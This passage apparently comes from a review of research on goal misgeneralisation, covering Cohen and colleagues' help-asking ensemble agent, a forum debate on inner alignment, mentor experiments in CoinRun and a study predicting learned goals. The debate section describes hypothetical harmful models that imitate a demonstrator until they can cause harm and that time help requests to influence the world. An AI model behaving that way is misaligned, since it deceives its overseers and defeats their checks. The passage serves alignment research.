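The guarantee assumes that one of the agent's models is exactly right. Cohen and colleagues prove that if that model starts with weight w, it stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, that is at least 99%. As long as it stays, the agent never gives an action more probability on its own than the demonstrator would.

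The demonstrator's answers can still make an action more common than it would be if the demonstrator acted alone. Suppose model 1 is the true one. The robot goes right on its own with probability 0.3. It asks with probability 0.6, and the demonstrator then goes right with probability 0.3, so the total probability of going right is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48. An action's probability can rise by a factor of at most 1 + q, where q is the probability of asking, so the agent resembles the demonstrator more closely as it asks less. Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control remains unlikely with the agent in control. This applies even where a mistake can't be undone, provided that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it.

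They limit the asking by proving that the expected sum of q³ over all time is at most

A × (24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of actions. The agent may never stop asking altogether, but it has to ask less and less often. The numerical limit is extremely loose. With two actions and the values above, it is about 5 × 10¹⁵, while a step with a 10% chance of asking adds only 0.001 to the sum.

The agent asked for help far less often than this in a small simulation, where it recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. It chose among about half a million models of the demonstrator, which by design included the true one. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about three eighths of the steps involved a client, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of its recommendations.

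Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is often unrealistic and that they have no general advice for estimating w, which the designer needs to know to choose α. In CoinRun, the agent would ask about a moved coin if one of the models it kept favoured heading for the coin and another favoured going right. If every model it kept favoured going right, the agent would run past the coin without asking.

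### The forum debate

Cohen presented the result to other alignment researchers in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The inner alignment problem is the danger that training produces a system whose goal differs from the intended one. For example, one of the agent's models might predict the demonstrator perfectly until it has a chance to cause harm.

In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano described a case in which learning would be very slow. If there are N models and each wrong one errs on a different decision, each answer eliminates only one model, so the agent may have to ask roughly N questions. Cohen agreed and added that the proven limit is even worse, but considered the case unrealistic because many wrong models usually fail on the same decisions. With a million models, eliminating half with each answer takes about 20 answers, whereas eliminating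 one at a time could take nearly a million.

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different rule for simple yes-or-no predictions. If the harmful models start with a total weight of at most ε, the agent can act without asking when the models predicting one answer outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, because the harmful models alone can't account for that lead. The number of questions then grows roughly with log(1/ε) + ε/δ, where δ is a lower limit on the true model's starting weight. Christiano agreed that this answered his objection for a predictable demonstrator, but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

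Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, raised broader objections. One is that the method needs to keep the good model, which could drop out through bad luck. Suppose the good model predicts the demonstrator's views on flowers and a harmful one predicts her views on butter. If butter comes up often, the good model loses weight, and the only models left may be harmful ones whose predictions agree. Cohen replied that the proof already covers the agent's whole life. He argued that if no model is perfectly accurate, there should be both good and harmful models that predict her views on each topic, so the outcome depends on their relative weights. Demski remained doubtful because, without a perfectly accurate model, the proof no longer limits how much weight a good model can lose.

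Demski considered the timing of help the most serious problem. A harmful model can force the agent to ask for help by disagreeing with the other models, and it might do so just as a self-driving car has to swerve. Cohen answered that the agent learns what a person would do if asked for help at that moment. If the person would crash, the other models predict the crash, and the agent would crash even without asking. A system could therefore warn people a few seconds early and record how they drive once they are ready. He added that a harmful model has to predict wrongly to force a question, and so soon loses its place in the ensemble. Demski doubted that this would stop an intelligent adversary, which could still use the timing of its question to influence the outside world.

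The objection most relevant to present-day ensembles is that repeated training runs may all fail in the same way. Demski noted that neural network training produces one model at a time, so a designer would have to train perhaps 100 networks and hope that at least one was good. If agents trained with different seeds all learn to go right in CoinRun, training 100 of them may not help. Cohen didn't recommend training many networks either. He suggested looking for ways to extract varied models from a network, which he regarded as an unsolved research problem. DivDis and ACE try to solve a similar problem, but neither comes with Cohen and colleagues' guarantee.

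### A mentor who arrives too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested requests for help in CoinRun with a single agent instead of several models. They trained the agent with the coin always at the right, then let it ask a mentor for its next action on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The mentor was a second agent trained with randomly placed coins.

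At first, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty, for example when its most likely action had a low probability. Even when it asked rarely, it reached the coin more often than it did without help. But it was confident about going right until it reached the far wall, so it usually asked there, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then used a detector trained to recognise unusual screens. They gave it either the raw image or features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network. With these features, the detector worked better than the uncertainty measures, but no better than asking for help equally often at random moments. Random asking also clearly beat the uncertainty measures, probably because it brought help earlier in the level. Improving on an agent with no help is therefore weak evidence that a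 monitor has recognised the right moments to ask.

Two selectors were trained directly on the new levels to show what good timing could achieve. They decided when the mentor should act, and both did better than the mentor playing alone. The selector given the screen as input chose the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The selector given only the agent's features chose the mentor 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It had learned to choose the mentor near ledges, where the coin often lay.

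Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. The selector's behaviour is indirect evidence for this, and earlier layers might still represent the coin. If they are right, a monitor that relies on those features can't detect that the coin has moved.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

A designer could choose more useful ensemble members by knowing in advance which goals their training favours. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some learned a single goal, such as finding a red cross, and others learned two in sequence. Brown and Young then gave every agent a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs and running 100 episodes for each pair.

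The agents' choices were fairly consistent. One score per object, calculated separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects that agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first, even when the second didn't include them.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small mathematical model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a fixed level, and more noticeable features receive more of the increase.

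Suppose, for example, that the level is 4 and shape takes four fifths of each increase. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 3.2 and "red" 0.8. If the next goal is a black cross, "cross" already supplies 3.2 of the 4, so only 0.8 is missing. "Cross" rises to 3.84 and "black" gets 0.16. The agent would then choose a red ring over a black ring more often than not, although its latest goal was a black cross.

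The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. When they fitted the model only to agents with one goal, it still predicted the choices of agents with two goals better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well overall, so order explains only a small part of the differences.

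These preferences may not carry over to other tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young tested only simple mazes, with one type of network and one learning algorithm.

Brown and Young's results suggest giving ensemble members different training histories as well as different seeds. Members that first learned different goals might keep enough of their earlier preferences to disagree when the coin moves. However, Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed and didn't combine agents into ensembles, so their study doesn't measure how much disagreement different histories would add.
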